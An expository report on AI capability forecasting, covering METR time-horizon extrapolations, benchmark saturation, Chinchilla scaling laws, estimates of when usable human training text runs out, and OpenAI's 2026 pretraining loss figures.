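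The date when the time horizon reaches a working year depends less on the starting point than on the doubling time and the reliability required. Cotra gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but with four-month doublings, that range only moves the date between September 2027 and December 2028. Those dates assume 50% reliability, and an employer would hardly accept a worker who fails at half of all projects. Starting from one hour at 80% reliability in February 2026, the horizon would reach a working year in October 2029 with four-month doublings, and in mid-2032 with seven-month ones.

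Some forecasters expect the doublings to get faster. They argue that an AI that can plan a project lasting several weeks and correct its own mistakes has most of the skills it needs for one lasting several months. Todd reports this as a common view, but one of his readers objects that junior programmers who can build a major feature on their own can't necessarily lead a large software project for years. Long projects may need skills that short ones don't test, in which case each doubling would be harder than the last.

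An AI with a horizon of one working year would succeed half the time at well-defined technical projects that take one skilled person a year. That is far below the standard Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence, which is tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. Ten thousand people working 2,000 hours a year for ten years would put in 200 million hours, which is 22 doublings from 40 hours. Those doublings would take until early 2034 at four months each, or until 2039 at seven months each. This calculation stretches the measure far beyond its meaning, since no single task in METR's sense is that long. Still, it shows that extrapolation can put such a demanding form of superintelligence within a decade only if the faster pace continues for more than seven years.

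### From near zero to near perfect

Some benchmarks have gone from almost unsolved to almost solved in little over a year. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems, with the hardest in Tier 4. ARC-AGI-3 requires the player to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many disciplines.

| Benchmark | Best score around launch | Best score in late 2026 | Time between |
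|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (March 2026) | 79%, or 100% with an adapted setup (November) | 8 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2% with tools (November) | 22 months |

GPT-6 Astra achieved the FrontierMath score. According to QbitAI, it solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated. Anthropic reported the 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam for Claude Fable 5.2, and the early 8% comes from the paper by Phan and colleagues that introduced the test.

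A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 can depend greatly on how testers run it. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, verified that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but the model scored 70.3% with the standard setup. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

Such jumps can exaggerate how much models have improved. In the ECI formula, scores on a benchmark with a steep slope go from 5% to 95% over a small range of capability. This happens when most of the tasks are about equally hard, so a model that can solve one needs only a little more capability to solve nearly all of them. It is therefore hard to judge from a fast rise in scores how much the models improved. The rise does show that the tasks were not a lasting barrier, which matters for ARC-AGI-3 because people could solve all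 its environments when the best models scored under 1%.

### From scores to superintelligence

The tasks behind these trends differ from most work. METR designs its standard tasks so that a newcomer can understand them without background and a program can score them. Real jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge of what happened earlier. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it.

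The kind of task found in benchmarks is also the easiest to train on, because a program can grade the results for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress elsewhere may not have accelerated in the same way.

Data from inside the companies suggest that the gap is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% reliability and found that those extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the one from employees' real use of AI at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Faisal puts the internal horizons at an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

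This comparison is weakened because Naam inferred the long horizons from ECI scores, as METR had not measured them, and because employees may have asked for some things that no one could have done. But even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If it stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmarks by about 20 months at a pace of one doubling every four months, which would hardly affect a ten-year forecast. A growing gap would be much more serious, and Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than expected from the charts. Four months of data from one company is too little to show whether the gap will keep growing, but if it did, extrapolations from benchmarks would be badly wrong.

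Hong (2026) describes a similar gap in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for which Epoch tested six models on real tasks of its own. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

METR's November update also tested judgment by having models design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Two ratings are too few to show a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

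Evaluators are running out of hard tasks, even among those with clear answers. By the spring of 2026, the longest task in METR's suite took 30 hours, so a 40-hour horizon was beyond what the suite could measure directly. METR acknowledged in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and most human times in the new suite are estimates, according to Faisal. The 40-hour figure therefore depends heavily on estimates of how long people would need.

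*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that each new generation of tests costs more to create than the last. METR would need 60 person-years of skilled work to time two people on each of 30 year-long tasks, and the results would arrive a year later, after the time horizon had doubled three more times. Pretraining loss avoids this problem because it can be measured on the new text people keep writing, but it measures how well a model predicts text rather than what it can do.

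As public tests lose their value, more of the best evidence is held by AI companies, where outsiders can't easily check it. When METR studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Existing tests can't fully measure superintelligence, however much money is spent on them. A time horizon is based on how long people take to complete each task, so it can't cover tasks that no person can complete. Benchmarks with known answers are similarly limited to questions that someone can already answer. A score of 100% doesn't show whether a model is slightly or vastly better than the experts who wrote the questions. Solving open problems, as models did in mathematics in 2026, is direct evidence of ability beyond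 that of experts, but most of these problems come from fields where people can check answers they couldn't find themselves.

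## Why the supply of human text could limit training

Language models' measured ability has risen partly because developers trained larger models on more text. Developers can order more chips for the next model, but people write new text slowly. A scaling law relates a model's pretraining loss to its size and the amount of text it is trained on, so it can show how the loss would change if that amount stopped growing.

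### Loss, parameters and text

Researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens each, and recorded the loss of every one. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a single formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. Each term is a separate source of loss:

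- **E** is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because human writing is partly unpredictable.
- **A/N^α** is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters. It shrinks as the model grows.
- **B/D^β** is the penalty for learning from a limited amount of text. It shrinks as the training text grows.

The first published constants were wrong because the fitting program had stopped too early. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the colors in a published chart and refitted the formula. They obtained E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

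DeepMind tested the law by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or 1.974. A model a hundred times larger, trained on the same text, would use a hundred times as much compute and reach 1.909. Even an infinitely large model would only reach 1.892, because adding parameters does not reduce the third term, which depends on the amount of text. Using the same hundredfold increase in compute to train a model ten times larger than Chinchilla on ten times as much text would bring the loss down to 1.886, lower than an infinitely large model could reach with the original text.

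Training compute is roughly C = 6ND, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade parameters (*N*) against training tokens (*D*). The loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. For Chinchilla, both sides are about 0.028, so its balance was close to ideal. Since α and β are nearly equal, the best *N* and the best *D* both grow roughly with the square root of compute, and their ratio stays at around 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 into the compute formula gives C = 0.3D², which can be used to estimate how much text a given compute budget requires.

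| Training compute (operations) | Parameters | Tokens | Share of 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 2% |
| 10²⁶ | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 6% |
| 10²⁷ | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 19% |
| 10²⁸ | 9.1 trillion | 183 trillion | 61% |
| 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 15 trillion | 300 trillion | 100% |

The last column compares these amounts with the best-known estimate of all usable public human text. Under the rule, a developer would not need all of that text until its compute reached about 270 times 10²⁶ operations.

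*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed that the Chinchilla advice on balancing parameters and text is robust, but the loss penalty from limited text is less certain. With 300 trillion tokens, the remaining penalty would be 0.031 using the formula's original constants, 0.011 using the corrected ones, and 0.003 using those in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026). These figures extrapolate 600-fold beyond the largest training set in the original experiments, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute widens. If the formula holds, a shortage of text must eventually slow pretraining, but nobody knows the size of the penalty to within a factor of ten.

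### How much usable text exists

The figure of 300 trillion tokens comes from Epoch AI. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues made a first estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and replaced it with a much larger one in 2024. For the 2024 estimate, they first estimated the number of web pages in Google's index. They chose 100 words, from very common to very rare, measured how often each appears in a large sample of web text, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The median estimate was also about 250 billion, with a 95% range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The index appears to be about four times as large as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers use.

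Villalobos and colleagues make two adjustments to this raw stock to estimate the "effective" stock. They assume that only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on. They then allow for training on the same text several times, which increases the effective stock two- to fivefold, according to *Will we run out of data?*, Epoch AI's summary of the 2024 version of their paper. The resulting estimate is 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

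Discarding low-quality text shrinks the stock, and training on the rest more than once largely offsets that loss. If developers kept a fifth of the text and used it three times, the effective stock would be 60% of the raw stock. An effective stock of 300 trillion tokens would then mean about 500 trillion tokens of raw text, but only 100 trillion tokens of distinct text worth using.

The stock of text also grows. Villalobos and colleagues assume that each internet user produces a constant amount of text, so growth depends on population and the share of people online. However, Google's index showed no clear growth over the previous decade. Studies find that 2% to 16% of links break each year, so old pages may vanish about as fast as new ones appear. Google may also limit the size of its index, or the measurement may miss growth outside the West. Paying people to write would hardly help. Ten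 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

Newer figures mostly cover parts of the stock. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reuses Epoch's projection of 400 trillion tokens. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl at more than 100 trillion tokens. An index four times as large would hold over 400 trillion, which roughly agrees with the 500 trillion above. Common Crawl adds 3 to 5 billion pages a month to a collection of over 300 billion, so it would grow by only 12% to 20% a year even if every added page were new.

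### When demand would catch up

Training sets have grown much faster, by about 2.4-fold a year according to the figure that Shen and colleagues cite. Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways and gave them equal weight. One projection extends the past growth of training sets. The other forecasts how much compute the largest training runs will use and converts that into an amount of text, using the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The two agree until about 2030, after which demand grows more slowly in the compute-based projection because money, chips and electricity limit the compute available.

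In the median projection, demand for training text catches up with the supply of human text in 2028, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2032. By then the stock would have grown to about 400 trillion tokens, which corresponds to a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations.

These dates assume that developers follow the 20-token rule, but many have good reason not to. The rule gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run, so a company with many users may prefer to "overtrain" by exceeding the recommended number of tokens per parameter. At five times that number, the same compute uses √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, and Epoch's exhaustion date moves to 2027. At a hundred times, it moves to 2025.

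Progress would continue after the exhaustion date, because a developer could keep lowering the loss towards its floor by adding parameters while the text stayed the same. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could improve a model by as much as another hundredfold increase in compute would under the ordinary rule. It would require 100 to 1,000 times more compute and would sustain slowing progress for three to six years. Counting from their original median exhaustion date, progress would therefore plateau between 2031 and 2034.

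### Why the first forecast was wrong

The 2022 version predicted that developers would use up high-quality text much earlier, around 2024. Villalobos and colleagues looked at the training sets of the time, which were about half scraped web text, with the rest mostly books, scientific papers, code and news. They estimated how much text existed in digitized books, papers and public code, and assumed these would make up 30% to 50% of any good training set. This gave a total of about 9 trillion words, or 11 trillion tokens. Under this assumption, a shortage of books and papers would limit the size of the whole training set, however much web text was left.

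Databricks trained its DBRX model on 12 trillion tokens in March 2024, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion a month later, so training sets passed the estimated stock almost when forecast. Text did not run out, because researchers had meanwhile found that carefully filtered web text can work better than the curated sources. That finding raised the estimate of usable text fivefold, and the finding that models can train on the same text more than once raised it again. The projected date for running out moved by four years although the amount of text in the world had barely changed, and a similar discovery could move it again.

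### What developers have used since

Two later developments have opposite effects on the demand for text. Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest training runs to grow fourfold a year, from about 5 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 in 2023 to 5 × 10²⁸ in 2028. At that rate, the largest run in 2026 would take about 3 × 10²⁷ operations and 100 trillion tokens. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train. A run of 10²⁶ operations uses a thirtieth of the expected compute, which reduces the text required by a factor of √30, or about 5.5.

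Meanwhile, developers trained smaller models for longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that tokens per active parameter in models with downloadable weights had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. By August 2025, the ratio was 20 times the recommended one. For a fixed amount of computation, that increase multiplies the text needed by √20, or about 4.5. A training run of 10²⁶ operations at this ratio would use 82 trillion tokens, not far below the 100 trillion originally expected.

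Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. In a sparse model, most parameters are idle for any given token, and only the active ones count towards *N* in the compute formula. The next table uses data from Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* and, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from DeepSeek and from The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

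| Model | Tokens | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (March 2022) | 1.4 trillion | 70 billion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | 15.6 trillion | 405 billion | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 14.8 trillion | 37 billion | 400 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 15.5 trillion | 32 billion | 484 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
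| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33 trillion | 49 billion | 673 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained with a quarter of the compute of Llama 3.1-405B but on twice as much text. Not all of the extra text is overtraining, because sparser models need more tokens per active parameter. According to *On AI scaling*, the best ratio for Llama 3.1-405B was already 37 tokens per parameter, and a model with 97% of its parameters idle needs about six times as many per active parameter, or roughly 220. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about that sparse, and its actual ratio is three times its best ratio and 34 times the old rule of 20.

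Sparse models therefore bring the limit closer. At 220 tokens per active parameter, a run would use 300 trillion tokens with about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, a tenth of the compute in the first table. If the largest runs took 10²⁶ operations at the end of 2026 and grew fourfold a year, they would reach that level in early 2029. Under the 20-token rule, they would reach the limit at the end of 2030. Both dates fall within the range Epoch gave in 2024, even though most Claude models of 2026 took far less compute than Epoch had projected for that year's largest runs. However, Kaplan's statement covers only one company, and a single much larger run elsewhere would make both dates earlier.

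The published sizes of training sets have not kept up with the old trend of 2.4-fold growth a year. From Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, that trend would have given 36 trillion a year later, which is what Alibaba used for Qwen 3, according to *Common Corpus* (2025). Another year would have given 86 trillion, but DeepSeek used 33 trillion in 2026. The South Korean model *Motif 3* (2026) learned from 12.5 trillion, though other companies' software would divide the same text into more than 15 trillion. This could be an early sign of scarcity. It could also mean that developers of open models lacked the compute to use more. Several leading companies keep the size of their training sets secret, so the published figures are incomplete.

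### Useful text runs out first

Developers will run out of text worth using while the public web still holds plenty of text they haven't used. For the open model *Olmo 3* (2025), developers started with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 38.7 billion after a first round of automatic filtering, a cut of 85%. The filters removed non-English documents and shop-page phrases such as "items in cart", among other things.

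The shortage is already noticeable in NVIDIA's work on *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). NVIDIA had previously used a language model to rephrase only the best web pages. To get more distinct high-quality tokens, it then rephrased the second-best group, producing 2.1 trillion tokens from 110 Common Crawl snapshots. It also translated pages from other languages into English. NVIDIA would have had less reason to do this if good English text were plentiful. About 70% of the training text for Motif 3, a model from another developer, comes from NVIDIA's published collection, so separate developers partly draw on the same pool.

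Better crawling can find some more text. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) found no relationship between how thoroughly Common Crawl covers a site and how good its pages are. One crawl left out an estimated 58 million high-quality pages, containing about 58 billion tokens, even though their addresses were known. Even if a hundred crawls had each missed a different set of pages this size, the total would be about 6 trillion tokens, or 2% of the effective stock.

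New web pages are also a less reliable source of human text than they were. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of crawlable pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026. That share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before. At that rate, the total number of pages would have had to grow by about 11% over the past year to keep the number of purely human pages constant.

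This affects the growth of the stock more than its present size, since archives from before 2022 contain very little AI text. The share also varies by site, from 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, to 11.6% on the most central ones, such as Harvard's or the European Union's. An AI-edited page may still contain facts that only a person could have supplied, so counting all such pages as lost would be too pessimistic. But these pages make filtering harder, and DeepSeek filtered its web data to remove automatically generated and templated content.

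### Private text and legal limits

Private text could enlarge the stock considerably. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold around one quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens, and that messaging services such as WhatsApp hold about as many. Adding a high estimate for the public web brings the total to 3 quadrillion. But if training sets keep growing at their recent rate, tripling the stock would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half.

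Developers are unlikely to get most private text. Training on private messages would violate users' privacy, competing companies hold the data, and much of the text is probably of low quality. Shen and colleagues propose training on people's phones so that the data never leaves the device. They estimate that smartphones produced 33 billion gigabytes of data in five years. But that figure assumes one gigabyte per device and covers all kinds of data, so it is a poor guide to how much useful text there is.

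The law could shrink the stock of text available for training. According to *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), the legal status of training on public data was still unclear in November 2026, and lawsuits were increasing. Many rights holders have adopted technical barriers or legal terms against training, as *Common Corpus* notes. Blocking a crawler mainly reduces the supply of new text, since it doesn't erase copies that companies already hold. A court ruling against training on copyrighted work could affect those copies too.

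*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, gives an idea of how much a strict rule would leave. Its 8 terabytes come to roughly 2 trillion tokens, less than 1% of Epoch's effective stock. At 20 tokens per parameter, that would support a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly twice what Chinchilla took in 2022. Companies could buy licenses for more text, so the limit would then depend on what publishers charge.

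## How developers train beyond the text supply, and whether pretraining has slowed

Developers who run short of new human text can train on the same text several times, use methods that let a model learn more from each page, add images and video, or have models write more text. All of these work to some extent, but most of the published evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones. Loss records that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 are a more direct test of whether pretraining has slowed.

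### Training on the same text again

A model learns less from each further pass through the same text, because it can predict a passage it has partly memorized without learning anything general. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how fast the benefit fades in about 400 training runs, on models of up to 9 billion parameters. Their formula converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text:

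D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here *U* is the number of distinct tokens, *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass, and *R** is a constant they estimated at about 15.4. The values in the table are calculated from the formula.

| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of new text | Value of an average pass compared with new text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × *U* | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 × *U* | 93% |
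| 16 | 10.6 × *U* | 66% |
| 40 | 15.2 × *U* | 38% |
| Unlimited | 16.4 × *U* | Approaches zero |

Training on the same text four times is almost as good as training on four times as much text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens. After 40 passes, more repetition adds almost nothing.

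When Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of usable text, they assumed that repeating text in training would increase it two- to fivefold. Making four passes over the text therefore does not postpone the date when they forecast it will run out. Sixteen passes would postpone it, but the last of them would waste much of the computing power.

Repetition also limits how strictly a developer can filter. If it keeps only the best twentieth of the web, it needs twenty passes to train on as many tokens as the unfiltered web would provide. Patel and Han (2026) point out in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that strict filtering can require dozens of passes, which works worse than using a larger data set of lower average quality. The best threshold therefore depends on the size of the training run. A small model has little capacity and learns most from carefully chosen pages,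 while a large one can also use mediocre pages.

### Learning more from each page

Standard training methods date from a time when text was plentiful and computing power was scarce. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim et al., 2025) examines how a developer should train a model in the opposite situation, with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. Using 200 million tokens, the paper first confirms that simply adding parameters and passes over the text eventually makes a model worse, because the model memorizes its training text.

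They then combined several remedies. One was weight decay, which discourages memorization by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. It worked best at 30 times the usual strength, and with that setting, loss kept falling as the models grew. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Each model memorizes different incidental details of the text, so averaging cancels out some of their errors.

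Kim and colleagues estimated, by extrapolating to unlimited computing power, that a developer using all the remedies together could match the baseline's loss with 5.17 times less text. An ensemble of models takes a lot of computing power to run, so they also trained a single model, one-eighth the ensemble's size, to imitate it. The smaller model kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit.

Ordinary language models always predict the next token from the ones before it, but diffusion language models learn to fill in tokens hidden at random, so each pass over a page gives them a different task. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) estimated that the constant *R** is about 500 for diffusion models, compared with about 15 for ordinary ones. Repeated text stayed almost as useful to diffusion models as new text for around 100 passes, but they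 need much more computation before they overtake ordinary models.

These gains are large, but they come from small experiments. Meta trained Llama 3 on 75,000 times as many tokens as Kim and colleagues used. Kim and colleagues' scaling laws predict that the fivefold saving would persist with more text, though nobody has published a test at the scale of a leading model. Even if it persists, a developer whose training sets kept growing at the past rate of about 2.4-fold a year would use up the gain in less than two years.

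### Images and video

A model can process an image if software cuts it into small patches and converts each patch into one or more tokens. Video is a sequence of such images, usually with sound. Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that images, video and audio could plausibly triple the data available for training. Their estimate for all data in 2030, including repeated and synthetic data, ranged from 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens.

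Most of the data in video is in the pictures, and transcribing the speech adds little. *The New York Times* reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos. At 150 spoken words a minute, a million hours contain 9 billion words, or about 11 billion tokens, which is less than a thousandth of what Llama 3 was trained on.

It is less clear how much pictures help a model with text. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 30 billion parameters on pairs of data types, such as speech and text. In small models, the two types competed for capacity, so training on both made the model worse at each. The competition weakened as models and data sets grew, and a 30-billion-parameter model trained on speech and text did better than separate models for each. This suggests that the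 leading models are large enough to benefit, but a trillion tokens of video would probably help a model write proofs much less than a trillion tokens of textbooks would.

### Text written by models

Synthetic data has no obvious upper limit, since a developer can generate as much as it is willing to pay for. The main worry is model collapse, a progressive loss of quality when models learn from the output of earlier models. Suppose one page in a thousand mentions a rare disease. If a perfect model of those pages writes a thousand new ones, there is a 37% chance that none will mention the disease. If none do, a model trained only on the new pages can't learn about the disease, and neither can its successors. Real models also make mistakes, which their successors then learn as facts.

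Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that a language model with 125 million parameters deteriorated when successive generations were trained on generated text. They trained the model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement data set, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. When they prompted the ninth generation with a passage about medieval architecture, it produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. The damage was much smaller when they kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation's training data.

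Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that nobody deletes the human text after each generation. They compared replacing the old data with adding to it. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, the comparison has an exact answer. If the first generation has an error of *e*, then after *n* generations of replacement the error is *n* × *e*, and it grows forever. If the data accumulate, the second generation's output is only half of the total, the third's a third, and so on. The noise each generation adds shrinks with the square of its share:

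error ≤ e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = e × π²/6 ≈ 1.64e

The error therefore never exceeds 1.64 times its original value, no matter how many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models trained on children's stories. Loss rose with each generation when they replaced the data but not when they accumulated it.

This removes the threat of runaway collapse, but it doesn't show that synthetic text is as useful as human text, because a bounded error may still be too large. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) proves for a class of simple models that if even 1% of the training data is synthetic and slightly wrong, adding more data in the same proportions eventually stops helping, because the synthetic part adds a constant bias that more data can't average out. Developers therefore have good reason to check what a model writes before training on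 it.

In practice, the kind of synthetic text makes a great difference. Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than a thousand models on different mixtures. Some of the synthetic text was web pages that a model had rephrased, and some was textbook-style material that a model had written from scratch. Their main results were:

- **A mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds natural text** reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than natural text alone, when the data budget was large.
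- **Rephrased text alone** was no faster than natural text.
- **Textbook-style text alone** led to notably higher loss on many kinds of writing, and mixtures containing it showed some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict.

The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Kang and colleagues tested only one generation of synthetic data, but a company that trains each model partly on text from the previous one goes through many generations.

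Rephrasing a page can make its facts easier for a model to learn, though it can't add new ones. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI tested the effect of rephrasing for its model *Kimi K2* (2025), using a set of Wikipedia-style texts and a quiz of short factual questions. A model trained on the original text ten times answered 23.8% correctly. One trained on a single rephrased version ten times scored 27.4%, and one trained on ten different rephrasings once each scored 28.9%. All three models were trained on each fact ten times, so varied wording was more useful than exact repetition.

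Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, tried to get more out of a fixed data set without using a stronger model. Their model learned how related documents differ, then wrote new documents related to the existing ones. Training with these documents gave up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much distinct text would have given. This method is closer to what a leading company needs, since such a company has no stronger model to learn from.

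Models can also produce text that contains something new, if a program checks their work. A correct proof or working code can then become training data even if no person ever wrote it, and reinforcement learning depends on the same kind of check. Programs usually can't check work in history, medicine or everyday conversation this way, and synthetic text in those areas mostly rearranges what people have already written.

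Model collapse no longer looks like a reason to expect pretraining to fail if developers keep their human text and filter the synthetic text they add. It is still unclear how far synthetic text can replace human text in the largest training runs. Patel and Han note that the leading companies clearly use synthetic data widely, but consider it an open question whether such data can enlarge a training set without harming the model. The companies that could answer this don't publish the mix of data they train on.

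### How much past progress came from better data

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on many combinations of recipe and text, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Comparing the models by loss would have been unfair because their training texts differed.

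Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computation a model needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Those are gains of about 1.5-fold a year from data and 1.2-fold from design. They were mostly independent, so a developer could combine them to cut computation about 44-fold. The 2019 data collection had only 9 billion tokens, from web pages that enough Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, public collections drew on the whole web, and a trained classifier selected the pages most likely to improve a model.

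If most progress comes from choosing training text well, it could slow once developers have made the best selection they can from a web that hardly grows. But the largest models in the experiment used 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of a 10²⁶-operation training run, and careful selection helps small models more than large ones. Patel and Han add that many new designs made it possible to train very large models at all, and that efficiency was not their main purpose. A test on tiny models misses that benefit. Their result is better evidence that data quality was important up to 2025 than that progress in the 2030s depends on it.

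### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

By 2025 many people thought pretraining had already slowed. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) described reports of disappointing returns, which most people blamed on a shortage of good text. It noted that the evidence was also consistent with more pretraining bringing little benefit even when good text is available. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, which came from the largest known training runs at the time, did not seem much better than models trained with far less computation.

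Outsiders could not test this because companies kept their loss figures secret. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding progress in AI, because most other methods only use the intelligence that pretraining creates. He wanted developers to use the measure to set shared safety standards.

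The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same code, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training, and measured their log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. The first column of figures below comes from *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報), and the other two are calculated from it. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct next token.

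| Base model | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 2.68 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.913 | 2.49 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

Most of the improvement after GPT-4 came in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, although almost three years separated them. Loss then fell steeply, starting with GPT-5.3.

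*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the data, leaving out the internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. The exact ratio is uncertain because only some of the 13 models came out after February. According to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR puts the ratio between 4 and 10, depending on how the trend is fitted.

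Under the scaling law fitted to DeepMind's experiments, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining avoidable loss. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the yearly fall in loss should therefore shrink, because less avoidable loss remains. For loss to fall seven times as fast from the same starting point, the yearly growth factor must be raised to the seventh power. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been doubling every year, for example, it would have to grow 128-fold a year instead.

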